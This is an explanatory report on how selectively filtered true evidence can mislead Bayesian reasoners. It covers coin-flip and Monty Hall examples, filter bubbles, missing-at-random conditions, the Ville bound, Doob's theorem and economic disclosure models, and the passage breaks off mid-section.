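# How selected evidence can lead a rational Bayesian to false beliefs, and what filter bubbles do

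## What it means for evidence to mislead a rational learner

Selected evidence is true information that reached a person because of its content. For example, a drug company may publish only the trials in which its drug worked, and a video site may queue up more of whatever its user last watched to the end. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have asked whether and when such evidence can leave a careful reasoner confident of something false. They usually define a careful reasoner as one who holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule, a theorem that determines how far a given piece of evidence should move a given belief. This report calls this reasoner the learner. The source is whoever or whatever passes the evidence on, such as a friend, a newspaper, a feed or a chatbot, and the selection rule is the procedure that determines which of the available facts the learner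 sees.

### Bayes' rule and a coin flipped ten times

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. Take the odds between two hypotheses before the evidence comes in (the prior odds), multiply them by the likelihood ratio, and the result is the posterior odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. "Likelihood" here means the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, not the probability of the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls this term unfortunate but now unavoidable.

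Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016) illustrates the rule with a medical test. One patient in five is sick, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, which makes the likelihood ratio 3. A positive result moves the odds to 3:4, a probability of about 0.43. A second positive from an independent test would triple the odds again.

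Zack Davis's *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, applies the same arithmetic to selected evidence. A coin is biased to land either Heads or Tails two thirds of the time, and the learner starts with 1:1 odds between the two. Someone who never states a falsehood flips the coin ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up Heads. The learner must now work out how probable it is that the coin favours Heads.

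Suppose the reporter had chosen flips four, six and nine in advance and would have announced them however they landed. Then the learner can treat them like flips seen directly. Each Heads is twice as probable from a Heads-favouring coin as from a Tails-favouring one (2/3 against 1/3), so the three Heads multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2. The odds that the coin favours Heads are then 8:1, which is a probability of 8/9, or 0.89.

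If the reporter instead announces every Heads and omits every Tails, the report is word for word the same, but silence about the other seven flips now means they were all Tails. Each Tails halves the odds, so they fall from 8:1 to 1:16, a probability of about 0.06. A learner who wrongly assumed the reporter was using the fixed list would overstate the odds by a factor of 128, a factor of two for each unmentioned flip.

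The result depends on the reporter's selection rule. A reporter who wants the learner to believe the coin favours Heads might pick three of the Heads at random and report only those. The probability that ten flips contain at least three Heads is 0.997 if the coin favours Heads and 0.70 if it favours Tails. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.4, and a learner who knows all this ends with a probability of 0.59 that the coin favours Heads. Such a report is very weak evidence, because the reporter could probably have made one like it even if the coin favoured Tails.

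Davis concludes that selective reporting will never mislead a Bayesian who knows the reporter's rule, but can badly mislead one who is mistaken about it. The word "never" will need some qualifying. The economist Olivier Compte's *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) reaches much the same conclusion using a model in which agents filter their own evidence. They are trying to tell two theories apart and, because they can process only so much, they drop the weak evidence and keep the strong. For some pairs of theories, the remaining evidence may favour the same theory whichever is true. Agents who know how this censoring shapes their data are not misled, but less sophisticated agents end up with biased beliefs.

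### The clever arguer

Davis was following up an older essay by Yudkowsky, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, which already contains the ten-flip coin and the remark that the answer could be "almost anything", depending on how the speaker came to mention those flips. Its main character, the clever arguer, comes from another Yudkowsky essay, *The Bottom Line*. In that essay, two boxes are up for auction and one holds a diamond. Various signs give evidence about which box it is in; for instance, boxes with diamonds more often carry a blue stamp. The clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins the bidding. The arguer writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with signs that favour B and leaves out those that favour A.

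Yudkowsky contrasts this figure with a curious inquirer, who lists the signs on both boxes before working out a probability for B, say 85%. The inquirer would have written a different number if the signs had been different, whereas the arguer would have written the same conclusion anyway. The arguer's conclusion is therefore evidence about little except which owner paid more.

The individual signs the arguer cites are harder to handle. Blue-stamped boxes really do hold diamonds more often, and a Bayesian can't ignore evidence. But an arguer with enough signs to choose from could apparently lead a listener to any conclusion, even if the law forbids untrue statements. Yudkowsky answers that the listener has also learned that a speaker following a certain procedure chose to mention the stamp, and that the likelihood ratio should use the probability of this larger event.

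The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, has the same structure. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides money, and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room. The contestant sees the same empty room whatever rule the host follows, but whether to switch to door 3 depends on that rule. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, switching wins two times in three. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally good. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already found the money, switching always loses.

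None of this justifies dismissing everything an interested party says. As Yudkowsky points out, "That argument was filtered" can be said in reply to any argument, and people will tend to say it when they dislike the argument. Someone who follows a dispute closely already knows the best points on their own side. Hearing an opponent's point gives that person no reason to suppose that there are further, unseen points against it, so they have to count it. A newcomer who has heard only one side should worry about unseen points on the other.

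### Bad luck, ignorance and systematic error

Whether Davis's "never" holds depends on what counts as being misled. A learner can see all ten flips of a Heads-favouring coin and still conclude that it favours Tails, because such a coin gives six or more Tails about 8% of the time. This error comes from bad luck, not selection, and no way of reasoning from ten flips alone could rule it out. More flips make it much less likely. In a hundred flips, a Heads-favouring coin shows more Tails than Heads about one time in 5,000.

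A source can also keep the learner ignorant, as the reporter who always picks out three Heads does. If the coin favours Tails, a learner who knows the reporter's rule ends at 0.59 for Heads, just on the wrong side of even, because there was little to learn from the reports. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a social example in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018). Somebody whose whole network consists of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics will hear all about new opera and ballet, but may miss the fact that the country is sliding into fascism, because the network has poor coverage even though everyone in it is trustworthy. Knowing the selection rule helps here only where silence is informative, as it was when the reporter announced every Heads. The learner cannot use the rule to recover what a source would have left out whatever the truth was.

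Systematic error is different because more evidence makes it worse. Suppose a coin favours Tails, a reporter mentions only Heads, and a learner believes that the reporter chooses which flips to mention at random. After thirty flips, the reporter has mentioned about ten Heads, and the learner's odds that the coin favours Heads reach 1,024:1. After sixty flips, the reporter has mentioned about twenty, and the odds exceed a million to one.

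This learner cannot come to suspect the reporter, even though a Heads-favouring coin gives ten Heads in a row less than 2% of the time. Bayes' rule only shifts belief among the hypotheses the learner started with, and this learner started with two kinds of coin and only an impartial reporter. Statisticians call such a set of hypotheses misspecified because it gives no probability to the process that actually produces the data. A learner who had allowed even a 1% chance of a Heads-only reporter would, by the twentieth Heads in a row, consider that by far the most likely explanation. A source that mixed in a few Tails would be harder to detect.

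In a more extreme case from Davis, a coin that lands Heads 99% of the time is flipped ten thousand times and produces about a hundred Tails. A reporter whom the learner wrongly trusts to be impartial can report only the Tails, one at a time. If the learner's other hypothesis is a coin that lands Tails 99% of the time, each report multiplies the odds in its favour by 99, and three reports bring them to nearly a million to one. All three reports are true, and the reporter still has about ninety-seven Tails left to report.

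A lone reporter of this kind is fairly easy to spot if others report on the same coin, because their accounts will not match. Davis worries more about well-meaning people who all leave out the same things. In Davis's parable, a three-sided die lands blue, green or grey equally often, and each face stands for a fact that seems to help the Blue party, the Green party or neither. Residents of a Green city risk promotions and friendships if they report fewer than three green facts for every blue one. A newcomer who takes their reports for a fair sample will think green facts are three times as common as blue ones, and comparing residents' accounts will not help. Davis admits that the example is invented, and it proves nothing about any actual city. Davis's slogan, "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind", sums up the partial remedy it suggests, which is for people to be open about what they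 leave out.

### Who does the selecting

Writers on news and the internet have their own terms for one-sided evidence. The terms differ mainly in who applies the selection rule, which affects how much the learner can know about that rule.

Selective exposure is a learner's choice of sources that tend to agree with what they already think. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues (2016), in *Should we worry about filter bubbles?*, call it self-selected personalisation, and give the example of an opponent of immigration who reads a lot about the problems it causes and avoids figures on what the country has gained. Such a choice can be reasonable. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) models a person who can choose what kind of evidence to gather and wants to minimise the probability of ending up wrong. The best choice is neutral when the prior is one half and becomes fully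 biased as the prior approaches 0 or 1.

A person who picks the evidence is at least well placed to know how it was picked, but people forget. Nguyen imagines a believer in the Paleo diet who chooses trusted peers because they believe in it too, and is then reassured that they all agree. Choosing them this way guaranteed their agreement, so it ought to count for much less than agreement among people chosen on other grounds.

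The activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" in the book *The Filter Bubble* (2011) for the one-sided supply of information that might result when software personalises search results and feeds. Pariser's *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book, describes the programs behind these services as prediction engines, which use what a user and similar users have done to predict what the user will want next. Pariser thought it was new that each person is alone in the bubble, that nobody chooses to enter it, and that it is invisible. Viewers of a partisan television channel can guess how the editors lean and allow for it, but users of a search engine are not told what it has inferred about them, so they may easily take the results to be unbiased. In an interview with The Marginalian, *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Pariser recalled not having known that Google tailored its results to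 individuals, and then running a search alongside a friend and getting almost entirely different results.

In terms of the coin example, Pariser's fear is that millions of people are reading a report on flips four, six and nine without knowing that a rule selected those flips. Whether this fear is justified depends partly on what users know. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues note that some people understand that Facebook personalises its feed and use it for that reason. It depends even more on whether the algorithms produce a one-sided supply of information, which has to be measured.

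An echo chamber, in the broad sense, is a group whose members hear mostly one another. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who made the term prominent, says that members select what they hear by sorting themselves into such groups. People like to read what confirms their opinions, so freedom of choice can lead them into like-minded company, where, Sunstein told the Harvard Gazette in 2017, they will probably become more extreme and more confident. In *A prison of our own design* (2017), Sunstein adds that echo chambers can lead people to believe falsehoods that are difficult or impossible to correct, such as the claim that Barack Obama was not born in the United States.

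Nguyen thinks this usage conflates two things. Nguyen calls a group that merely fails to hear certain voices, for whatever reason, an epistemic bubble, and counts Pariser's filter bubbles as one variety. Nguyen reserves "echo chamber" for a group that also teaches its members to distrust outsiders. Members of an echo chamber may hear plenty of contrary evidence and give it no weight, so exposure to the other side, which can burst an epistemic bubble, may leave them more convinced than before.

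Few researchers keep to these distinctions. The Reuters Institute's literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, does separate echo chambers from filter bubbles. It defines a filter bubble as an echo chamber that ranking algorithms produce without any active choice by the user, whereas an echo chamber may have any cause, including its members' own preferences. But *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which covered 129 studies, found that authors often use the two terms interchangeably, and it uses "echo chamber" for both. It also found that results vary with the method. Studies of whether people connect with others like themselves often report echo chambers, while studies of what people see across all their media tend to cast doubt on them.

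## Proofs about a learner who knows how the evidence was selected

Zack Davis claims in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* that selective reporting never misleads a Bayesian who knows the reporter's rule. A good deal of mathematics supports this claim, most of it older than the web. Such a learner moves towards the truth on average, seldom becomes confident of a falsehood and, under stronger assumptions, eventually finds the truth. All the proofs assume that the learner updates on having been shown a fact, not just on the fact itself.

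### Updating on being shown something

A source that passes on a true fact x gives the learner two pieces of information: x is true, and the source showed it. If a hypothesis H is true, the probability of both together is

P(shown x | H) = P(x | H) × P(shown | x, H)

Here P(x | H) is the probability that x is true if H is, and P(shown | x, H) is the probability that the source passes x on if both are true. The likelihood ratio for H against a rival is the product of these two probabilities under H divided by the same product under the rival. If the source is equally likely to pass x on under both hypotheses, the P(shown | x, ·) factors cancel and the learner can update on x alone.

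In the Monty Hall problem, the showing does all the work. The contestant has picked door 1 and sees the host open door 2 on an empty room. Door 2 would be empty if the money were behind door 1 and also if it were behind door 3, so the bare fact favours neither. Suppose that one host knows where the money is, always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, and tosses a coin if both are empty. Another host has no idea where the money is and simply tosses a coin between doors 2 and 3. The contestant sees door 2 open and empty with these probabilities:

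| Where the money is | Host who knows | Host who opens a door at random |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Door 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Door 3 | 1 | 1/2 |

The odds between doors 1 and 3 go from 1:1 to 1:2 with the host who knows, which favours switching, but stay at 1:1 with the host who guesses, so switching then makes no difference.

The contestant needs to know how the host chooses between two empty doors, as well as that the host knows where the money is. If the contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 with probability q when doors 2 and 3 are both empty, then after door 2 opens the probability that the money is behind door 1 is q/(1 + q). This is 1/3 for a host who tosses a fair coin, but it can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

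Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, call a learner "naive" if it conditions only on what the message states. The naive learner's list of possibilities contains only the places where the money might be. Bayes' rule gives the right answer when applied to a larger list, which pairs each place with what the host might do if the money is there. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) also traces the error to a list of possibilities that cannot represent the selection rule. In one of its examples, someone rolls a die and announces either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6", choosing at random when both are true. After hearing "1, 2, 3 or 4", a naive learner gives the number 3 a probability of 1/4. The right figure is 1/6, because a 3 would have produced the other announcement half the time.

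### When the learner may ignore the selection rule

The contestant facing the random host can safely be naive. In *Inference and Missing Data*, a study of data sets with gaps in them, the statistician Donald Rubin (1976) gave two general requirements for a Bayesian to do the same. First, the data must be "missing at random". This technical term means that, given the facts the learner has seen, the probability of this particular pattern of showing and withholding is the same whatever the withheld facts are. The withholding need not be haphazard. Second, the selection rule must be "distinct" from the thing the learner wants to know. *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) explains that for a Bayesian this means independent priors, so that finding out how the source selects would not, on its own, tell the learner anything about the hypothesis.

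The proof is short. Write θ for the unknown quantity and φ for whatever the learner does not know about the selection rule. To find the probability of what the source has shown, the learner adds up terms, one for each possible set of withheld facts. Every term includes the probability of this pattern of showing and withholding. If the data are missing at random, that probability is the same in every term and comes outside the sum:

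P(everything received | θ, φ) = P(this pattern | facts shown, φ) × P(facts shown | θ)

Only the last factor contains θ, so with independent priors, the posterior for θ is the same whether or not the learner models the selection.

Rubin's condition allows the selection to depend on the content of the facts shown. A doctor who orders a scan only after a worrying blood test meets the condition, because the blood tests that determine which scans are missing are in the records. An experimenter who flips a coin until Heads is five ahead, then stops and reports every flip, also meets it, because the decision to stop depended only on reported flips. A reporter who announces only Heads does not, because the missing flips were left out for being Tails. A firm that runs more trials the more it privately believes in its drug breaks the requirement of independence even if it publishes every trial, because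 the number of trials is itself evidence.

Rubin's condition concerns only the pattern that occurred, but Seaman and colleagues found that many later authors replaced it with a stricter one covering every pattern that might have occurred. A Bayesian needs only Rubin's condition. Suppose a host knows where the money is and opens door 2 whenever it is empty. If door 2 opens, the contestant may ignore the rule, because the host would have done the same with the money behind door 1 or door 3. If door 3 opens, ignoring the rule would be a bad mistake, because the money must be behind door 2. Grünwald and Halpern prove more generally that if a source has two possible messages that can both be true at once, a naive learner cannot be right about both, unless the probability that both are true is 0 or 1. They also describe a procedure that always makes naive updating correct, in which the source picks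 a question by a process unrelated to the answer and then reports the answer whatever it is. The host who opens a door at random follows this procedure.

Rubin called these the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the selection always leads to correct inferences. Seaman and colleagues think it is still an open question whether substantially weaker conditions would be enough for a Bayesian. They also point out that "missing at random" describes the learner's model of the selection, which may not match the real process. A learner who mistakes a partisan newspaper's stories for a random sample of the news formally meets Rubin's condition but is still wrong about the news.

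### The average posterior equals the prior

Suppose that the learner lists every message e that the source might send, counting silence as a message. Before any message arrives, the learner can work out the average of the possible posteriors, weighting each by its probability:

Σ P(e) × P(H | e) = Σ P(H and e) = P(H)

The learner's average confidence in H after hearing from the source, weighted by how likely the learner thought each message was, equals the prior. If some messages would raise that confidence, others must lower it, so no selection rule the learner knows is sure to raise it. In Davis's example, a reporter picks out three Heads whenever ten flips contain at least three. The learner's confidence rises to 0.59 about 85% of the time, but in the remaining cases there are too few Heads to pick from and it falls to about 0.01.

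This also gives a quick check on naive reasoning. In a puzzle that Grünwald and Halpern discuss, a jailer will execute two of three prisoners, a, b and c. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. If a reasons naively, he lowers his estimate of his own risk from 2/3 to 1/2 whether the answer is b or c. Both posteriors are below the prior, so they cannot average to it, and the reasoning must be wrong. If the jailer tosses a coin to decide which one to name when both b and c are to die, the risk to a stays at 2/3 after either answer.

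The average above is taken over the learner's own uncertainty, so it includes both cases where H is true and cases where H is false. Let p be the prior probability of H and R the posterior. When H is true, the expected posterior is E(R²)/p. The overall average of R is p, and the average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so E(R²)/p is at least p. The expected posterior when H is false must therefore be at most p. So a source whose rule the learner knows cannot, on average, move the learner away from the truth.

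### The 1/k bound

A result about averages allows for rare large errors, but another theorem limits their probability. If H is false, the probability that the odds for H ever rise to k times their starting value is at most 1/k. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2011) traces this result to the 1939 thesis of the mathematician Jean Ville, who thought of it in terms of betting. A gambler who starts with one dollar, bets at fair odds and never bets more than they have has at most one chance in k of ever holding k dollars.

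To prove it for the learner, write L for the factor by which the odds for H have risen so far, so that L starts at 1. Given everything shown up to now, let q(e) be the probability that the next message is e if H is true, and r(e) its probability if H is false. When e arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies L by q(e)/r(e). If H is false, e arrives with probability r(e), so the expected multiplier is

Σ r(e) × q(e)/r(e) = Σ q(e) = 1

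(The sum is less than 1 if some messages are possible only when H is true.) So if H is false, L is like the gambler's fortune, and the next message does not increase it on average.

If we freeze L when it first reaches k, or after N messages if it has not reached k by then, the frozen value still averages at most 1, because no message was expected to increase L. If c is the probability that L reaches k within N messages, those cases contribute at least k × c to the average. The other cases contribute at least zero, because L is never negative. Therefore k × c ≤ 1, so c ≤ 1/k. This bound holds for every N, so it holds however long the source keeps sending messages.

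A learner who starts at 50% and reaches 99% has gone from odds of 1:1 to 99:1, so k is 99. If the hypothesis is false, this happens with probability at most 1/99, or about 1%. The bound is weaker for a learner who starts with more confidence in the false hypothesis. Starting at 90%, the odds need to rise only eleven-fold to reach 99%, so the bound is about 9%.

The bound is often nearly exact. de la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, show that after any number of messages

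1 = k × c + overshoot + decrease + remainder

The overshoot is the average amount by which L jumps past k, the decrease is the expected loss in L before it reaches k, and the remainder is the average of L over the cases where it has not reached k. The bound is exact only when all three are zero. For a learner who starts with even odds and sees every flip of Davis's coin, the odds double or halve at each flip, so they can pass 99:1 only by jumping from 64:1 to 128:1. If the coin favours Tails, the probability that the odds for Heads ever reach 128:1 is exactly 1/128. In the long run, k × c contributes 99/128 of the total, the overshoot contributes the other 29/128, and the decrease and remainder contribute nothing.

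The proof holds however cunning the source is, even if it knows the truth, chooses each message in light of the last, and stops when it likes. The learner only has to be right about r, the way the source would behave if H were false. The learner's q, which describes how the source would behave if H were true, can be any set of probabilities that add up to 1. A mistake in q cannot invalidate the bound, though it may keep the learner from recognising a true H. A useful question for a reader who fears being misled is therefore what the source would be showing if the claim were false.

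### Learning in the long run

A bound on error does not promise that the learner will learn anything. The probabilist Joseph Doob proved a theorem in 1949 that does, and Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, gives a full statement and proof. The assumptions, apart from some technical ones, are these:

- Chance draws the true value of the unknown quantity θ from the learner's prior.
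- Given θ, the observations are independent of one another and all follow the same distribution.
- Different values of θ produce different distributions of observations, a property called identifiability.

Then, with probability 1, the posterior concentrates around the true θ as observations accumulate. The idea behind the proof is that the frequencies in an endless series of observations determine their distribution, which by identifiability determines θ. The posterior must converge, and it converges on the θ that the whole series determines.

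When a learner sees the facts only through a source, the observations are the source's messages, so identifiability requires the selection rule to produce different distributions of messages under different hypotheses. If a reporter announces only the Heads and never reveals how many flips there have been, the messages are the same whichever way the coin is biased. A learner who knows this rule never moves from the prior. This form of Doob's theorem also does not apply when independence fails, as it can when a feed chooses its next item based on the user's last click.

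The probability in "with probability 1" is the learner's own. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes, a learner whose prior puts everything on θ = 0 can never learn any other value. The theorem still holds for this learner, who gives every other value probability zero. Miller thinks critics make too much of such examples. If θ has a finite number of dimensions and the prior spreads some probability everywhere, the values at which learning fails have zero volume. But Miller grants that the theorem cannot be used to determine whether learning fails at any particular value, which *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) describes as the theorem's major drawback. With infinitely many dimensions, the set of values at which learning fails can be very large even for a prior that looks sensible.

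David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem in 1962 about two learners with different priors. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets it out for learners who watch the same endless stream of data. Let P and Q be their probabilities for the stream, and suppose that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Then, with Q-probability 1, their forecasts of the rest of the stream merge, so that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero. Both learners can be sure of this beforehand only if each gives positive probability to every event that the other considers possible.

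In QuantEcon's simulation, a sceptic who expects Heads on 11% of flips and an optimist who expects it on 89% watch a coin that lands Heads 65% of the time. After 600 flips, the largest difference between their forecasts has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains why they converge. Strictly speaking, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not cover this run, because both learners gave zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65.

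The theorem applies only to learners who see the same stream, so it does not guarantee that two people with different personalised feeds will come to agree. For learners who share a stream, it shows only that their forecasts of the stream merge, and their beliefs about the world may still be far apart. Two people who watch the Heads-only reporter will agree that the next message will be "Heads", but they can disagree for ever about the coin.

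### Foregone conclusions

If a Bayesian's probabilities are countably additive, no experimenter can design a study that is certain to move her belief in a chosen direction, because posteriors that are all above the prior cannot average out to it. Countable additivity means that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them occurs. The statisticians Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, who call using such a study reasoning to a foregone conclusion, showed that the averaging argument depends on this assumption. Leonard Savage's axioms, a standard foundation for Bayesian reasoning, don't require it. They allow probabilities that add up properly only over finite lists, as Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) point out in *Merging and Testing Opinions*.

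The 1/k bound can fail if probabilities are only finitely additive. For example, a learner gives H a probability of one half and waits to hear a positive whole number n. If H is true, n has probability 1/2ⁿ. If H is false, every number is equally likely. Countable additivity rules out this second distribution, because each number would need a probability of zero and the zeros would have to add up to one. Finite additivity allows it. Every number then has a positive probability if H is true and zero probability if H is false, so the learner becomes certain of H whichever number arrives. This happens even when H is false, so the bound fails completely.

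Goldstein (2001) analyses a paradox of this kind in *Avoiding foregone conclusions*. It requires infinitely many possible messages, so it hardly matters to someone reading a newspaper. A related paradox arises when statisticians use "improper" priors, which spread belief evenly over an infinite range. The paradox also affects claims about the infinitely long run. Pomatto and colleagues show that, without countable additivity, two learners who start with compatible opinions and see the same data may disagree for ever.

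### Silent sources and uncertain rules

A source that shows nothing, regardless of the truth, does not violate any of these guarantees. Its silence is equally probable under every hypothesis, so the posterior stays at the prior, and a learner who starts out 90% confident in a falsehood stays 90% confident. The 1/k bound limits how often a source can push people into error, but it does not guarantee that the source will correct errors they already hold.

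Most learners are also unsure of the selection rule. They can still apply Bayes' rule by spreading a prior over the rules a source might follow, though no computable learner can do this calculation in every case. The 1/k bound then holds on average over that prior, but it may fail badly for the rule the source actually follows. Suppose the learner gives the actual rule a probability of w, conditional on H being false. The chance of a k-fold rise under that rule is then at most 1/(k × w). For a learner who starts at 50%, the bound on reaching 99% confidence in a falsehood is about 10% if w is a tenth. If w is a hundredth, the formula gives slightly more than 100%, so it sets no limit.

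The learner who allows a 1% chance that a reporter mentions only Heads, and otherwise trusts the reporter to be impartial, can still be misled for a time. Suppose the coin favours Tails and the reporter does mention only Heads. If the learner starts from even odds, five reports will always leave them about 91% confident that the coin favours Heads. Because the learner allowed for a biased reporter, further reports of Heads then raise their suspicion, and by the twentieth report their confidence is back to about 51%.

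Uncertainty about the facts can weaken the bound in the same way. Suppose the learner wants to know whether a quantity is above or below zero, and it is very slightly below. An experimenter takes noisy measurements, reports them all and stops only when the average looks convincingly positive. The average is very likely to reach that point. The bound still holds on average over the negative values the learner thought possible, but values this close to zero have very little weight in that average. If the learner gives the actual selection rule zero probability, w is zero and the bound disappears, which is the situation Berk's theorem describes.

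## Models of an interested source facing a reader who expects selection

A source that wants something from the learner will choose the selection rule that serves it best. The proofs so far took the rule as given, but economists try to derive it from the source's motives. They model the source and the learner as players in a game and look for an equilibrium, in which the source's rule is its best choice given how the learner interprets its messages, and the learner interprets them correctly given that rule. In most of these models, the source can omit facts but cannot lie, and the learner knows what the source wants.

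### Unravelling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers cannot look inside before they pay, but they know the seller has counted the apples. They can count the apples themselves after buying, so they would catch a false label. The seller may still leave the box unlabelled or use a vague label such as "at least three apples".

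A seller with a poor box can't pass it off as average by leaving off the label. Suppose that every number of apples is equally likely and that buyers start by paying for 50 apples when there is no label. Every seller with more than 50 then does better by labelling the box. Once buyers notice this, they know that an unlabelled box holds at most 50 apples and 25 on average, so they pay for 25. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples then add labels too, the price of an unlabelled box falls to that of 12.5 apples, and so on until only sellers with empty boxes leave off the label. Economists call this unravelling.

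Buyers can also infer the exact quantity from a vague label. They take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. Grossman's buyers therefore assume the worst consistent with what the seller says, so the seller can do no better than to tell them everything.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who holds any number of pieces of data. The proof uses the fact that the average posterior equals the prior. Let x be everything the salesman knows and r the report he makes. He could always have revealed x in full, so the buyer's estimate of quality after hearing r must be at least as high as it would have been after seeing x:

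E(quality | r) ≥ E(quality | x), for every x

But if we average over all the data the salesman might have had, both sides equal the buyer's original estimate. If one quantity is never below another and their averages are the same, the two must be equal. So the salesman never gains by hiding anything that matters to the buyer.

Grossman wanted to know whether the law should force sellers to disclose what they know, and this argument implies that a law against lying is enough. But the argument holds only if disclosure costs nothing, buyers know which facts the seller would like them to believe, and buyers know that the seller has the facts. Milgrom points out that the buyer in the model can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is much harder to check than the weight of a diamond. Buyers must also think all this through, and a later section covers experiments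 on whether they do.

### When the source may have nothing to show

If buyers are unsure whether the seller has any evidence, unravelling stops early. Dye (1985) used this idea in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* to explain why managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts, even when publishing it would not harm the business. Investors can't tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

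A simple case shows how far the process goes. Quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller has proof of it with probability p, and otherwise can only stay silent. Buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. Call the price of a silent seller's product s. A seller with proof shows it only if the quality is above s, so the silent sellers are of two kinds. A fraction 1 − p of all sellers have no proof, and their average quality is 1/2. A further fraction p × s have proof of a quality below s, and their average is s/2. The price must equal the average quality of everyone who is silent:

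s = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × s × s/2] / [(1 − p) + p × s]

When half of all sellers have proof, this simplifies to s² + 2s − 1 = 0, which gives s = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Sellers who can prove a quality below 0.41 stay silent and still receive 0.41, because the sellers with no proof raise the average quality of silent sellers. If buyers start by paying 0.5 for silence, the price drops to 0.417 in the first round and 0.414 in the second, and then hardly changes.

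| Chance that the seller has proof | Quality below which sellers with proof stay silent | Share of silent sellers who are hiding proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

Even a 1% chance that a seller has no proof is enough for sellers with the worst 9% of qualities to gain by hiding their proof. The buyers know the selection rule exactly and pay the right price on average, but they cannot tell silent sellers apart, so they overpay every one who is hiding something and underpay most of the others. Accordingly, Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds that a firm withholds less as investors become more likely to know whether it has received any information.

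### Dropping observations from a large data set

Drug companies and firms seeking approval for a merger may hold tens of thousands of observations, and a regulator can more easily verify that the submitted data are real than that they are complete. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, asks what such a source will leave out if the learner does not know how much data the source started with. The source needs to delete only enough unfavourable data to make the rest look like a complete data set from a better world.

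One of Gao's examples concerns an algorithm that forecasts rain. These are the proportions of each result for a good algorithm and a poor one:

| Result | Good algorithm | Poor algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast dry, stayed dry | 60% | 40% |
| Forecast rain, rained | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast rain, stayed dry | 10% | 30% |
| Forecast dry, rained | 10% | 10% |

Suppose the owner of a poor algorithm has 1,500 results, of which 600 are correct dry forecasts. The owner keeps all 600 and deletes 350 of the 450 false alarms, along with 50 missed rainfalls and 100 correct forecasts of rain. The 1,000 results that remain have exactly the proportions of a good algorithm, so the learner cannot tell from them that any are missing.

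The deletions remove a third of the owner's data, so the amount that remains is also evidence about the algorithm. In the two-quality version of the example, the learner starts out 50% confident that the algorithm is good. The learner also thinks the owner most likely has about half of the largest possible data set, with much smaller and much larger amounts less likely. If the results fit a good algorithm and amount to at least two thirds of the maximum, the learner becomes certain that the algorithm is good, because the owner of a poor one could not have that much left after the deletions. If they amount to half the maximum, the learner's confidence is 57%, and if they amount to less than a third, it falls to 31%.

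This last figure applies to honest owners too. Someone with a good algorithm and few results shows everything, and the learner ends up less confident than before, because an owner with a poor algorithm and 50% more results would have submitted the same thing. Selective disclosure in this model helps sources with a lot of data and a bad product, and hurts those with little data and a good one. The game has several equilibria, and Gao's results describe the one that is best for the learner. As the learner's uncertainty about the size of the data set shrinks to zero, the imitation stops working and the learner gets full information again. A public register that fixed the number of trials in advance would have this effect. Recording results in finer categories can also help, because it may reveal a kind of result that a poor product seldom produces.

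### Sources who can pass on only one story

Politicians and newspapers often have room for only a few of the facts they know. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) models a source that has many noisy readings of some quantity, such as the danger of a disease, and may send just one to a learner. The source wants the learner to act on the truth, but with the action shifted somewhat in the source's preferred direction. The learner knows the size and direction of that shift and how many readings the source has.

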